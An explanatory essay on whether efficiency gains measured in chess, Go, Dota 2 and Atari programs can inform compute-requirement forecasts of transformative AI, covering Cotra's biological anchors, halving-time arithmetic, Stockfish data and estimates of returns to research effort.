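# Whether efficiency gains in game-playing AI generalize to forecasts of the compute needed for transformative AI

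## How compute forecasts of transformative AI use algorithmic progress

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by automating most research. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. In one type of forecast, called a compute-requirement model, the forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative system, then works out when a developer could afford that much. Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications.

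The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time as researchers find more efficient methods, a trend called algorithmic progress. Forecasters need to estimate its rate, and chess and Go have some of the longest and cleanest records for doing so. Computers have played chess since the 1950s, the rules have hardly changed, and anyone with a copy of an old program can match it against a new one. But chess and Go are unlike most of the work that people do, so forecasters disagree about whether a rate from games belongs in a forecast of AI that automates science.

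### The requirement, the budget and the yearly reduction

The "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set the pattern for these forecasts. It concerns a "transformative model", a single AI system that would have an impact like that of the industrial revolution if many copies ran at once. The research group Epoch AI, in *Grokking Bioanchors*, divides her question in two: how much compute such a model would need with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford it. Compute is a convenient yardstick because, unlike ideas, it can be counted. It has also mattered historically, since many methods that now work well are decades old and only became competitive once researchers had more compute to run them on.

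The requirement is the hard part. Training a modern AI system is a huge amount of trial and error, and the cost depends on how big the system is and how long each try takes. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per effective horizon) × (number of effective horizons)

A subjective second is the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. The effective horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is about a second for labelling a photograph and might be years for learning to run a research project. The number of horizons needed for training grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Cotra put the compute per subjective second at about 10¹⁶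 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and the parameter count at about 3 × 10¹⁴. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the compute required ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon's length.

She also estimated the compute needed for transformative AI in very different ways. One method counts the computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 and, after adjustment, gives a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP. Another counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She weighted the estimates from each method and combined them into one probability distribution, with 10 percent reserved for the chance that all of them were far too low.

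The budget is easier to estimate because it follows measurable trends in developers' spending, FLOP per dollar, and the length of training runs. Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* expresses the comparison between requirement and budget in dollars. If the requirement is 10³³ FLOP and a dollar buys 10¹⁷, training costs 10¹⁶ dollars, or ten quadrillion, which nobody can pay. But cheaper chips lower the price of each FLOP, better algorithms reduce the number of FLOP needed, and the amount somebody would pay rises. The forecast is the year in which that amount first covers the cost of training.

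Compute forecasts usually represent algorithmic progress as a halving time, the time it takes for the required compute to fall by half, which is the same as the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency. Cotra chose two to three years, deliberately slower than the rate measured in image recognition, and progress in language models has since been considerably faster. Later models kept her structure but changed the inputs. For example, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how a neural network improves as it grows, whereas Cotra based it on biology.

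### The formula, and what a halving time is worth

Suppose the requirement with today's algorithms is K times the largest training run that anyone can afford today. The affordable run grows by a factor g each year, and the requirement halves every h years. After t years the budget has risen by gᵗ and the requirement has shrunk by a factor of 2^(t/h), so the two meet when gᵗ × 2^(t/h) = K. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives:

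t = ln K / (ln g + ln 2 / h)

This example sets K to one million, purely for illustration. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a gap of a million would put the requirement at about 5 × 10³² FLOP. The example sets g to 3.6, the yearly growth factor for physical compute that Alexander reports, using Epoch AI's figures, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The last column below uses a slower g of 1.87, which follows from Cotra's assumptions that, after 2025, spending doubles every two years and the price of compute halves every two and a half.

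| Halving time | Requirement falls each year by a factor of | Years to close the gap, g = 3.6 | Years to close the gap, g = 1.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| 16 months | 1.7 | 7.7 | 12.1 |
| 30 months | 1.3 | 8.9 | 15.3 |
| no algorithmic progress | 1 | 10.8 | 22.1 |

The choice among the four halving times matters, though perhaps less than one would expect while budgets grow this fast. At g = 3.6, the fastest and slowest halving times give dates less than five years apart. At the slower growth rate, the dates are ten years apart, because more of the progress then has to come from algorithms. Later sections trace the four halving times to their sources.

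So the importance of the dispute over h depends on how long the spending boom lasts. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. With g = 5, the range in the table would be 3.7 to 7.3 years. That pace probably can't last long. According to *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, an update of a later compute model, it can continue only until around 2030, after which each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the data centres for its next generation of systems.

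The forecast date depends only on the logarithm of the gap K, so it is fairly insensitive to errors in the compute requirement. With g = 3.6 and a halving time of 16 months, a tenfold error in K moves the date by 1.3 years, and the thirteen orders of magnitude between Cotra's brain-lifetime and evolution estimates move it by a little under seventeen years. Shortening the halving time from 16 months to 8 brings the date forward by 1.7 years, as much as making the requirement 22 times smaller.

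The formula is a simplification. It holds g and h constant, whereas Cotra let the trends level off. She capped spending on a training run at 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP, and capped algorithmic progress at a level that depended on how the compute requirement was estimated. She also used a distribution over K, so her result was a probability for each year rather than a single date. In both cases, the main difficulty with h is that nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody can measure how fast the compute needed to train one is falling. Any value for h has to come from some other task where people have measured it.

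### Three quantities that all go by the name of progress

Games offer such measurements, but "progress in chess" can refer to several things, and only one of them is h. Two of the measurements start from a fixed playing strength, usually on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A 100-point rating lead predicts that the stronger player will score about 64 percent of the available points. Holding Elo constant lets a researcher measure how much less computation a newer program needs to play at the same strength.

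Play-time compute is the compute a finished program uses to choose each move. A classical chess program searches possible continuations, and a better one can reach the same Elo while examining fewer of them. For example, if a new program with one minute per move scored evenly against an old one with sixteen minutes on the same machine, play-time compute at that strength would have fallen by a factor of sixteen.

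Training compute is the computation a developer uses once, to produce the program. It can be enormous for a program that learns from millions of games, but it can fall when a new method produces an equally strong player from a shorter training run.

The h in the formula is the halving time of training compute, because K is a gap in training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly defines software progress as needing less training compute for the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. Training a program can take far more compute than running it. Alexander gives the example of the language model GPT-3, which would take tens to hundreds of years to train on the sort of computer that suffices to run it. The two can also move in opposite directions, since a developer may train a game-playing program for longer so that it needs less search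 during play. Using a chess engine's play-time halving time in the formula therefore assumes that training compute would have fallen at the same rate, which needs its own evidence.

The remaining quantity is the returns to research effort, which economists write as r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. It comes from models in which research effort drives progress. Cotra instead assumed that the compute requirement falls at a steady rate over time. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, replaced that assumption with a growth model from economics, in which the requirement falls faster as more money and people go into research.

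The halving time h depends on both r and how fast research effort grows. If effort doubles every d years, efficiency doubles r times in that period, so h = d / r. With an r of 1.5, the halving time is 16 months if effort doubles every two years and 32 months if it doubles every four. Two fields with the same returns can have very different halving times if research effort grows faster in one of them. Slow efficiency gains in a game might mean that good ideas were scarce, or only that research effort grew slowly. An estimate of r can be based on the compute used for playing or for training, so that distinction matters here too.

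The value of r also matters to forecasters if AI systems come to do the research themselves on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles the research effort, which produces r further doublings. The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if r is below 1, so a constant h is the wrong input in either case.

### What games have that most work lacks

Even a perfect measurement of the fall in training compute for Go would directly describe only Go. Three features of games affect whether the trend applies to other tasks. A win signal is an automatic, undisputed indication of whether an attempt succeeded, such as checkmate. A simulator is a program that reproduces the task's environment, so that attempts require only compute. Self-play is training in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent always matches its strength.

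Some work outside games is nearly as easy to check, because a program can verify the result, as with code that has tests or a formal mathematical proof. An open-ended task, such as choosing a research direction, takes judgement, time or evidence from the real world to assess. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's method for lay readers, Karnofsky lists this problem among the reasons the method could predict too early a date for transformative AI. Buying the compute is not enough unless someone can also give the system a huge number of tries at the task that matters. The rules of a game make this possible, but Karnofsky allows that it may be prohibitively difficult for such a task.

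Forecasters who favour using rates of algorithmic progress from games argue that games, unlike almost any other field, provide long records at a fixed standard of performance, with the effect of better hardware separated out. Others think those rates are too fast, because researchers could aim directly at a narrow target with unlimited, easily generated practice, so forecasts that use them will predict transformative AI too early. Some think the rates are too slow, because games never drew the money and talent that now go into general AI systems. Still others consider them largely uninformative, because reducing the compute needed to play chess differs from reducing the compute needed to train a system to do science.

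## What has been measured in chess, Go and Dota

Computer chess records mostly cover playing strength, not computation. Each year's best program is rated on whatever machine it runs on, so ratings rise as both programs and computers improve. Estimating a halving time from these records requires separating the two effects, and most of the uncertainty in the older figures comes from that step.

### Chess and Go up to 2013

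In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) worked out how fast ratings had risen, estimated how much of the rise faster hardware would have produced without any new ideas, and credited the remainder to software.

The overall rise in chess programs' ratings is fairly well established. The year-end leaders on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list gained about 50 Elo a year between 1985 and 2007, and an older calculation by L. Stephen Coles gave roughly 40 a year from 1960. Grace settled on about 50 a year over four decades. Progress was smooth until 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 jumped well ahead of its rivals. The rating lists show little improvement over the next five years.

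The contribution of hardware is much harder to measure. In the 1970s Ken Thompson matched versions of his chess machine Belle that differed only in how many moves ahead they searched. Each extra level of search was worth about 200 Elo for players rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that searching one level deeper requires a machine about six times as fast. Together, the two estimates imply about 77 Elo for each doubling of speed. Contributors to computer-chess forums put it nearer 60. In 2008 the Swedish association moved its tests to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program gained 120 points, of which Grace could attribute only 0 to 30 to the doubled processor speed.

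Levy and Newborn also argued for a large hardware effect on the grounds that, between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained about 200 points for each level of search that faster hardware added. Crediting that whole gain to hardware would leave no room for better software, which Grace found implausible. She compared two versions of Rybka on equivalent hardware. Version 1.1, the best program of 2006, rated about 200 points below version 4.1, so software was clearly contributing. She concluded that the estimates were very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gain in chess.

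She reported shares of a rating gain, which can easily be converted into a halving time. If software and hardware each supply half of the gain, software has added as much strength as the doublings in computer speed. Speed doubled roughly every two years for much of this period, so the compute needed to play at a fixed strength would also have halved about every two years. The halving time can also be calculated from the ratings. Software's half of a gain of 50 Elo a year is 25 Elo, which gives a halving time of 29 months if a doubling of speed adds 60 Elo, or 37 months if it adds 77.

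All of these halving times are for the compute used during play. The programs judged positions by rules that programmers wrote and tuned by hand, so there was hardly any training compute to reduce.

Grace measured progress in Go by handicaps. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and the number needed to make the match even measures the gap in strength. She found that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. Part of the evidence came from the Ing challenge, in which the year's best program played strong teenagers for prizes that grew as its handicap shrank. Progress there was uneven and slightly under a stone a year. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change in three others. Later ratings came from an online Go server where programs could run on any hardware their owners chose.

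Programmers had measured the effect of extra compute in Go more directly, by varying how many simulated games a program could run before each move. Doubling the compute added around 100 Elo in the middle of the range, and the gains shrank as compute grew. Grace judged that hardware again explained around half of all progress, which implies a halving time of about two years. The evidence is weaker than for chess because nobody recorded the hardware used for many of the ratings.

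Grace's report also covers fields such as factoring large numbers and solving logic problems. Overall, she found that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. At the low end, if computer speed doubles every two years, algorithms would halve the compute needed every four years. She cautioned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than the ones people care about, so she advised treating many such estimates as optimistic.

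### Stockfish from 2013 to 2024

The record improves a great deal with Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test changes by having versions play each other on a shared network of computers called Fishtest. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used 255 data points from 2013 to 2024 to build a curve of the program's efficiency. They inferred the compute savings from the ratings, using a published relationship between Stockfish's speed and its strength:

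efficiency gain = exp(Elo gain / 142.987)

By this formula, a gain of 99 Elo doubles efficiency, and a gain of 200 Elo roughly quadruples it. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year, so the compute needed for a given level of play halved about every 15 months if that rate is continuous, or about every 19 months if it compounds once a year.

The project's own figures fit the shorter estimate. The Stockfish developers wrote that version 14 was at least 400 Elo ahead of version 7, a top program in 2016. The same formula converts 400 Elo to a sixteenfold gain in efficiency over five years, or a halving time of 15 months. This is only a partial check, since both calculations use the same formula and ratings from the same project.

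The estimated halving time depends heavily on the formula used to convert Elo into speed. If a doubling of speed were worth 60 Elo, as the forum contributors thought, a gain of 80 Elo a year would mean a halving time of nine months. Even so, software alone seems to have improved Stockfish by more each year than software and hardware together improved chess programs in earlier decades, though ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable.

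The curve climbs fairly steadily apart from a jump in 2020. A chess program scores positions as it searches, and Stockfish had calculated these scores from chess concepts that experts had written down by hand. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network, called NNUE, to do this instead. They had trained it on millions of positions that Stockfish had evaluated by searching to a moderate depth. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports an improvement of more than 80 Elo, depending somewhat on the hardware. By the formula above, 80 Elo is a 1.75-fold gain in efficiency, or about a year's worth of progress from a single change.

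Stockfish's neural network was slower to calculate than the handwritten rules. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the new version searched at about half the old speed but still played better. The network was fast enough because a move changes only a little of the board, so the program can recalculate part of the network and reuse the rest. The developers could therefore keep Stockfish on ordinary processors, and the efficiency curve covers both versions on the same type of hardware.

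But the change also moved computation out of play and into training. The efficiency curve leaves out the compute used to evaluate the millions of positions and to train the network on them. For version 14, the Stockfish developers trained the network on billions of positions that Stockfish had evaluated and billions more from Leela Chess Zero, a separate neural-network program that learned chess through self-play. So the compute Stockfish needed to play at a given strength fell while the compute used to prepare it rose. A forecaster who used the 15-month figure as h, the halving time of training compute, would be using a number that is short partly because training compute went up.

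Erdil and colleagues built the curve mainly to estimate r, the returns to research effort, discussed in the next section. They were cautious about summarizing software progress in a single number, because an innovation may save more compute in a large application than in a small one.

### Training compute in Go and Dota

Training compute only became worth tracking once game programs learned from millions of games. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, directly measured the fall in training compute, which is the quantity the forecasting formula requires. Its main result was that the training compute needed for image recognition halved every 16 months. The paper also made one comparison in Go and one in Dota 2.

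The Go comparison is between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two programs by the company DeepMind that learned through self-play. The calculation in the paper's appendix has two parts. AlphaZero's full training run took an estimated 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero also matched AlphaGo Zero's strength well before its run was over, after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. Multiplying the two gives:

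4.4 × (700,000 / 390,000) ≈ 8

An eightfold reduction is three halvings. The systems were about a year apart, so the halving time is about four months, the same as the shortest in the previous section's table.

The factor of 4.4 is an estimate that Hernandez and Brown took from an earlier OpenAI analysis, and the second factor assumes that every training step used the same amount of compute. Without the second factor, the halving time would be 5.6 months. A bigger problem is that the comparison has only two points, so it can't show whether that year was typical. Hernandez and Brown lacked the information to extend it back to the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

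The Dota comparison is harder to interpret. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only part of the map. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made around 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute match, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its training from June 2018 to April 2019, when it beat the world champions, Team OG. Training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). OpenAI then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch in two months, using about 150 petaflop/s-days. Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

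Hernandez and Brown rounded the saving in training compute for Dota to fivefold, or 2.3 halvings. They counted two months between OpenAI Five's match against OG and the Rerun result, which gives one halving every 25 days.

Much of the saving came from training Rerun with the final design and the final version of the game from its first day, so it used no compute on learning things that no longer applied. While OpenAI Five was training, its developers kept altering the network, the rewards and the parts of the game it could handle, and Valve, the company that makes Dota 2, kept altering the game. Starting again after each change would have cost too much, so Berner and colleagues carried the trained parameters over into the altered system, a procedure they called surgery and performed more than twenty times.

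Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that Dota 2's balance changed about every two weeks and that these changes accounted for some share of OpenAI Five's extra training compute, though they couldn't determine how much. That share doesn't reflect algorithmic progress, because OpenAI Five would have needed less compute with the same algorithms if Valve hadn't changed the game.

The 25-day figure also depends on the start date. Rerun's design came out of the ten months of work on OpenAI Five, so counting from the beginning of that run seems at least as reasonable. The fivefold saving then took about a year, which gives a halving time of about five months, close to the figure for Go. Both estimates leave out the compute used in development, because Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run. A company without OpenAI's ten months of experience could not have trained a program as good as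 Rerun with 150 petaflop/s-days.

Hernandez and Brown cautioned that their Go and Dota results covered short periods and that the gains came largely from one research group rather than a wide scientific community. They therefore thought the rates belonged to "a different regime" from those in image recognition and translation. They did not predict whether the trends would continue, but noted that after its eightfold first year, Go would need only another threefold gain over five years to stay ahead of image recognition. That would be a 24-fold gain over six years, or a halving time of nearly 16 months, so the eightfold first year is compatible with a long-run rate about four times slower.

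Ten years of training compute data for a single game would help to settle whether efficiency gains in games generalize to forecasts for transformative AI, but none of the measurements in this section provides that. The Stockfish record is long enough but does not include training compute. A later section discusses KataGo, a Go program whose developer set out to reduce the compute needed for self-play training.

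The long records of compute used during play could stand in for the missing record of training compute only if both fell at the same rate. In image recognition, the two fell at similar rates. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run a trained network at a fixed accuracy halved every 13 to 15 months, compared with 16 or 17 months for the compute needed to train it, though they had far fewer data points for running than for training. Stockfish's development since 2020 gives reason to doubt that the same holds for games.

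### Atari and the difference between samples and compute

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, measured a different quantity, the number of samples (here, frames of play) that programs needed to reach a given score when learning 57 old Atari video games by trial and error. Using published learning curves, he recorded the best result to date at each publication and fitted an exponential trend to those records.

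To fix the level of performance, he used the scores of four programs that researchers had published one after another. The number of frames needed to match each of them halved at a different rate:

| Score to match | Halving time for frames needed |
|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 11 months |
| DDQN | 10 months |
| Dueling DQN | 15 months |
| C51 (2017) | 18 months |

Progress looks slower when the target is stronger. The difference may be partly noise, since the record for matching C51 changed only once in three years. But the halving time nearly doubles with the stronger target, whereas in image recognition the choice of target hardly mattered.

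A program can need fewer samples without needing less compute. For example, a program that learns from an eighth as many frames but updates its network eight times on each does as much training computation as one that updates once per frame. Many of the improvements in Dorner's data come partly from changes that use more compute per sample, such as updating the network more often or adding a second network to correct the first one's errors. In the most extreme case he cites, compute per sample rose by a factor of 32. He thought the increases were usually much smaller, and most of his Atari comparisons used networks of the same size, so compute efficiency probably improved too, but by less than sample efficiency, though he didn't measure it.

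Progress on Atari also depended heavily on what researchers were trying to improve. For years they had little reason to use fewer frames, because a simulator produces them easily. The most ambitious projects went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, which is 47.6 years of play at normal speed. When a few researchers worked on learning from very little data, they improved one existing program's sample efficiency more than tenfold just by adjusting its settings. Dorner warned that such tuning probably has diminishing returns and often doesn't transfer to new problems. He added that if the trends continued, within a decade programs would learn some of his tasks instantly, which he considered highly implausible.

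### How far the figures differ

The next table lists the results from the longest record to the shortest. The halving times for chess and Go up to 2013 are converted from Grace's shares, and Stockfish's from its yearly growth rate.

| Game | Quantity that falls | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, best programs | Play-time compute | Four decades to 2013 | 24 to 37 months |
| Go, best programs | Play-time compute | Three decades to 2013 | About 24 months |
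| Chess, Stockfish | Play-time compute | 2013 to 2024 | 15 to 19 months |
| Atari, 57 games | Frames of play | 2015 to 2019 | 10 to 18 months |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | Training compute | About one year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five to Rerun | Training compute | Two months | 25 days |

The halving times range from 25 days to 37 months, a factor of about 45. At 37 months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.25 a year, and at 25 days it would fall by a factor of about 25,000. If the gap is a million-fold and affordable compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the forecasting formula gives 9.2 years to close the gap at the slowest rate in the table, 7.5 years at Stockfish's 15-month halving time, 4.1 years at AlphaZero's rate and 1.2 years at the Dota rate. Nobody should take the Dota figure seriously, given Hernandez and Brown's own caveat, but the other dates still span about five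 years.

The two figures for Go differ by a factor of six, so the choice of game can't explain most of the spread. Some of it comes from what was measured, since the fastest rates are for training compute and the slowest are for play-time compute. The length of the record also seems to matter, because the halving times shorten almost in step with it. Researchers tend to compare two systems when the newer one is a clear improvement, so a short record is likely to catch a jump and miss the slow periods around it. Over August 2020 alone, Stockfish's halving time would have been less than six weeks, whereas over eleven years it was more than a year. The short records are also more recent, from years when AI research was attracting much more money, so progress may have sped up. With only two data points for each training-compute result, there is no way to tell how much of the difference comes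 from selective comparison and how much from faster progress.

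## The case for learning from games

People who recommend chess as evidence about transformative AI argue from a shortage of data, without claiming that playing chess is much like doing science. A forecaster needs to know how readily research makes software more efficient, and in most fields nobody has kept a long and clean enough record to tell.

### Evidence from several fields at once

In his 2021 post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that chess was not the field most relevant to future AI, but that it had an unusually long history and an unusually clear and consistent measure of performance. The task was the same for chess programs in 2021 as in 1995, whereas image recognition researchers moved on to harder tasks as their programs improved, which makes progress there difficult to measure over time.

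Christiano wanted to know how much AI would improve once investment in research grew enormously, as it might if developers applied AI to AI development. He was thinking of improvements such as adjusting a neural network's design, training it with a better algorithm, or combining it with search in a better way. He agreed that these differ from improvements to a chess program but thought they were related. If doubling research effort had doubled performance in a few different fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks. If such returns were very rare, he would doubt that they could last in neural networks, even after seeing them hold for the first few orders of magnitude.

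The best reason to look beyond modern neural networks is probably that their record is short and covers a period of booming investment, so it can't show whether high returns persist. Chess can at least show whether they persisted in one field.

Several readers of the post disagreed. One argued that the strongest programs for such games use neural networks trained through self-play, which would have been impractical on old computers, so comparing old and new programs would mostly measure the arrival of neural networks. Christiano replied that this would be right if progress in neural networks were unrelated to progress in other software, but that he had seen no evidence that it was. Another reader suspected that chess appealed to researchers because its progress had been so steady, and asked why transformative AI would resemble it. Some problems have improved almost entirely through faster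 hardware, and others through a single paper that cut the compute needed by a huge factor.

Christiano answered that the kind of AI that helps with research is more like chess, factoring or image classification than like multiplication, where there is little room for better ideas. The reader had described progress in chess as a slow accumulation of little tricks, and Christiano thought this was also true of machine learning. He also compared two imaginary forecasters, one who dismisses each field as unrepresentative and so never learns about any of them, and another who learns facts about many fields. He would bet on the second being more accurate about most topics.

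This is a good argument for giving chess some weight, but it doesn't settle how much. It also depends on evidence from several fields, since chess alone would be a sample of one. If chess, factoring, logic problems and image recognition all showed similar returns to research, a forecaster would have a reason to expect the same of the next field.

Hernandez and Brown, who measured the fall in training compute for image recognition and Go, suggested that chess, Go, SAT solving and the training of AI systems might share a trend because all are "optimization problems of interest." SAT solving means finding true or false values for variables that make a long logical formula true. In all of these problems, a program searches an enormous number of possibilities for one that scores well, and a better algorithm finds an equally good one with less calculation.

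If there is a shared trend, a forecaster could take the halving time from the best-documented problem and apply it to AI training. The halving times for image recognition (16 months) and the chess engine Stockfish (15 to 19 months) are similar, but the compute needed for linear programming, a standard method for planning and scheduling problems, halved only about every six years.

### Carrying over returns to research

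A halving time depends partly on how fast research effort grew, so a more careful version of the argument carries over r, the returns to research effort, rather than the halving time itself. The forecaster assumes that doubling research effort would improve AI training about as much as it improved chess programs, then calculates the halving time from how fast effort on AI is growing.

The usual way to estimate r is with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of an economy. Erdil and colleagues applied it to software:

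(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, so the left side is its growth rate. I is the amount of research effort at that moment, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent β describes how much harder further progress becomes as efficiency rises. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as efficient improves half as fast for the same effort. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort makes progress only twice as fast.

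If both exponents were zero, efficiency would grow at the same rate regardless of research spending. A fixed halving time like Cotra's relies on this assumption.

The equation leads to r as follows. Suppose effort grows at a steady yearly rate g_I, and efficiency has settled into growing at a steady rate g_A. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be too. For A^(−β) I^λ to stay constant, the drag from harder problems has to cancel the push from extra effort exactly:

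β × g_A = λ × g_I, and so g_A / g_I = λ/β = r

So the returns to research effort are the ratio of the two exponents.

Two estimates of r recur in these forecasts, 0.825 for Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. Each doubling of effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^r, or about 1.8 for the first estimate and 2.6 for the second. After ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in effort, efficiency would have risen about 300-fold in the first case and 16,000-fold in the second.

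The difference between the two values of r matters much less for forecasts in which people do the research than for forecasts of what happens after AI systems take it over. If research effort doubles every two years, the two values give halving times of 29 and 17 months. In the first section's example of a million-fold gap, with affordable compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the gap closes in 8.8 and 7.8 years respectively. That one-year difference is small next to the other uncertainties in the forecast.

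### Why it matters whether r is above 1

In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the calculation assumes that AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort is then the amount of chips, c, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on them, A. Putting I = cA into the Jones equation gives:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

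The growth rate therefore rises with efficiency if λ is larger than β (r > 1) and falls if λ is smaller. In the first case, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite in a finite time, though in reality some limit would prevent this.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the threshold with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two systems need three months for the six and four systems need four and a half months for the eighteen, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two systems finish it in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. The work needed for each doubling triples in the slow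 case, which corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and rises by half in the fast case, which corresponds to an r of about 1.7.

If r is slightly below 1, progress slows but continues. With the exponents that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6 percent longer than the one before, and after ten doublings the pace would have fallen by a little under half. In Eth and Davidson's harsher example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, but software would still improve about 30-fold in slightly under a year. So whether r is 0.9 or 1.1 matters less for progress in the first few months than for how far the process goes.

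Stockfish's play-time record fits Cotra's formula awkwardly, but it is more relevant to the feedback loop above. The loop speeds up research by letting the same chips run more copies of a finished system, so it depends on how efficiently a system runs. The closest equivalent in chess is the compute used to choose a move. Epoch AI points out that the records for image recognition and Atari don't match the model in this respect, because the first measures training compute and the second measures the number of frames a program learns from.

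### The estimate for Stockfish

Christiano had offered smaller prizes for a credible estimate of total investment in chess programming over time, since the Jones equation requires a measure of research effort. Nobody has a record of how many hours people spent on chess programs, so Erdil and colleagues used the next best measure, the number of tests that Fishtest, Stockfish's shared testing network, completed each day. For efficiency, they used the Stockfish curve described in the previous section.

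They then looked for the values of β and λ that made the observed history most likely. Their version of the equation includes random variation, and allows for occasional upward jumps, because otherwise the arrival of the neural network in 2020 would have distorted the fit. The best fit was:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β (how fast progress gets harder) | 0.476 | 0.066 |
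| λ (gain from more effort at once) | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The estimated r of 0.825 is slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the data don't rule out a value above 1.

Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests had any detectable effect on progress. The best-known application of the Jones equation, to the American economy as a whole, fails even this basic check. They could not reject the possibility that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Researcher numbers and productivity had risen together so smoothly that 66 yearly observations were worth only about three for separating β from λ. For Stockfish, the number of tests and progress moved more independently. If the number of tests had no effect, a relationship as strong as the observed one would turn up only about 4 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.004).

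As a further check, they fitted the equation to the first 80 percent of the record and used it to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as likely under the version that included the number of tests as under one that left it out, which is a modest advantage. They chose the 80 percent cut so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part, but the fitted model still rarely produced a jump that large in simulations. They called the evidence weaker than they would like and thought that extra controls or a different model could overturn it.

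A much simpler method gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted estimate. It divides the annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency over the period, 55 percent, by the annual growth in the number of tests, 23 percent. At an r of 2.4, doubling effort would multiply efficiency by more than 5.

The division is only reliable if growth has settled into a steady state or λ is large, and neither seems true of Stockfish. When a project is young and easy improvements are still available, efficiency grows faster than its long-run rate, and the division counts all of that growth as a result of increased effort. At the fitted value of r, if the number of tests grew 23 percent a year, efficiency would grow only about 19 percent a year in the long run. Stockfish's halving time would therefore gradually lengthen from 15 months towards 44 months unless its developers increased testing at an ever faster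 rate. Projecting the 15-month figure forward for decades assumes that this slowdown won't happen, at least in AI.

### Estimates for four other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues made the same estimate for four other fields, which is the comparison that Christiano's argument depends on, but with much poorer data. For each field they had a single average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject. They therefore started from a deliberately vague assumption about r, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.03 to 37.5, and used the one observation to narrow it.

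| Field | Halving time | Median r | 90 percent range for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, training compute | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Atari, frames of play | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solving | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

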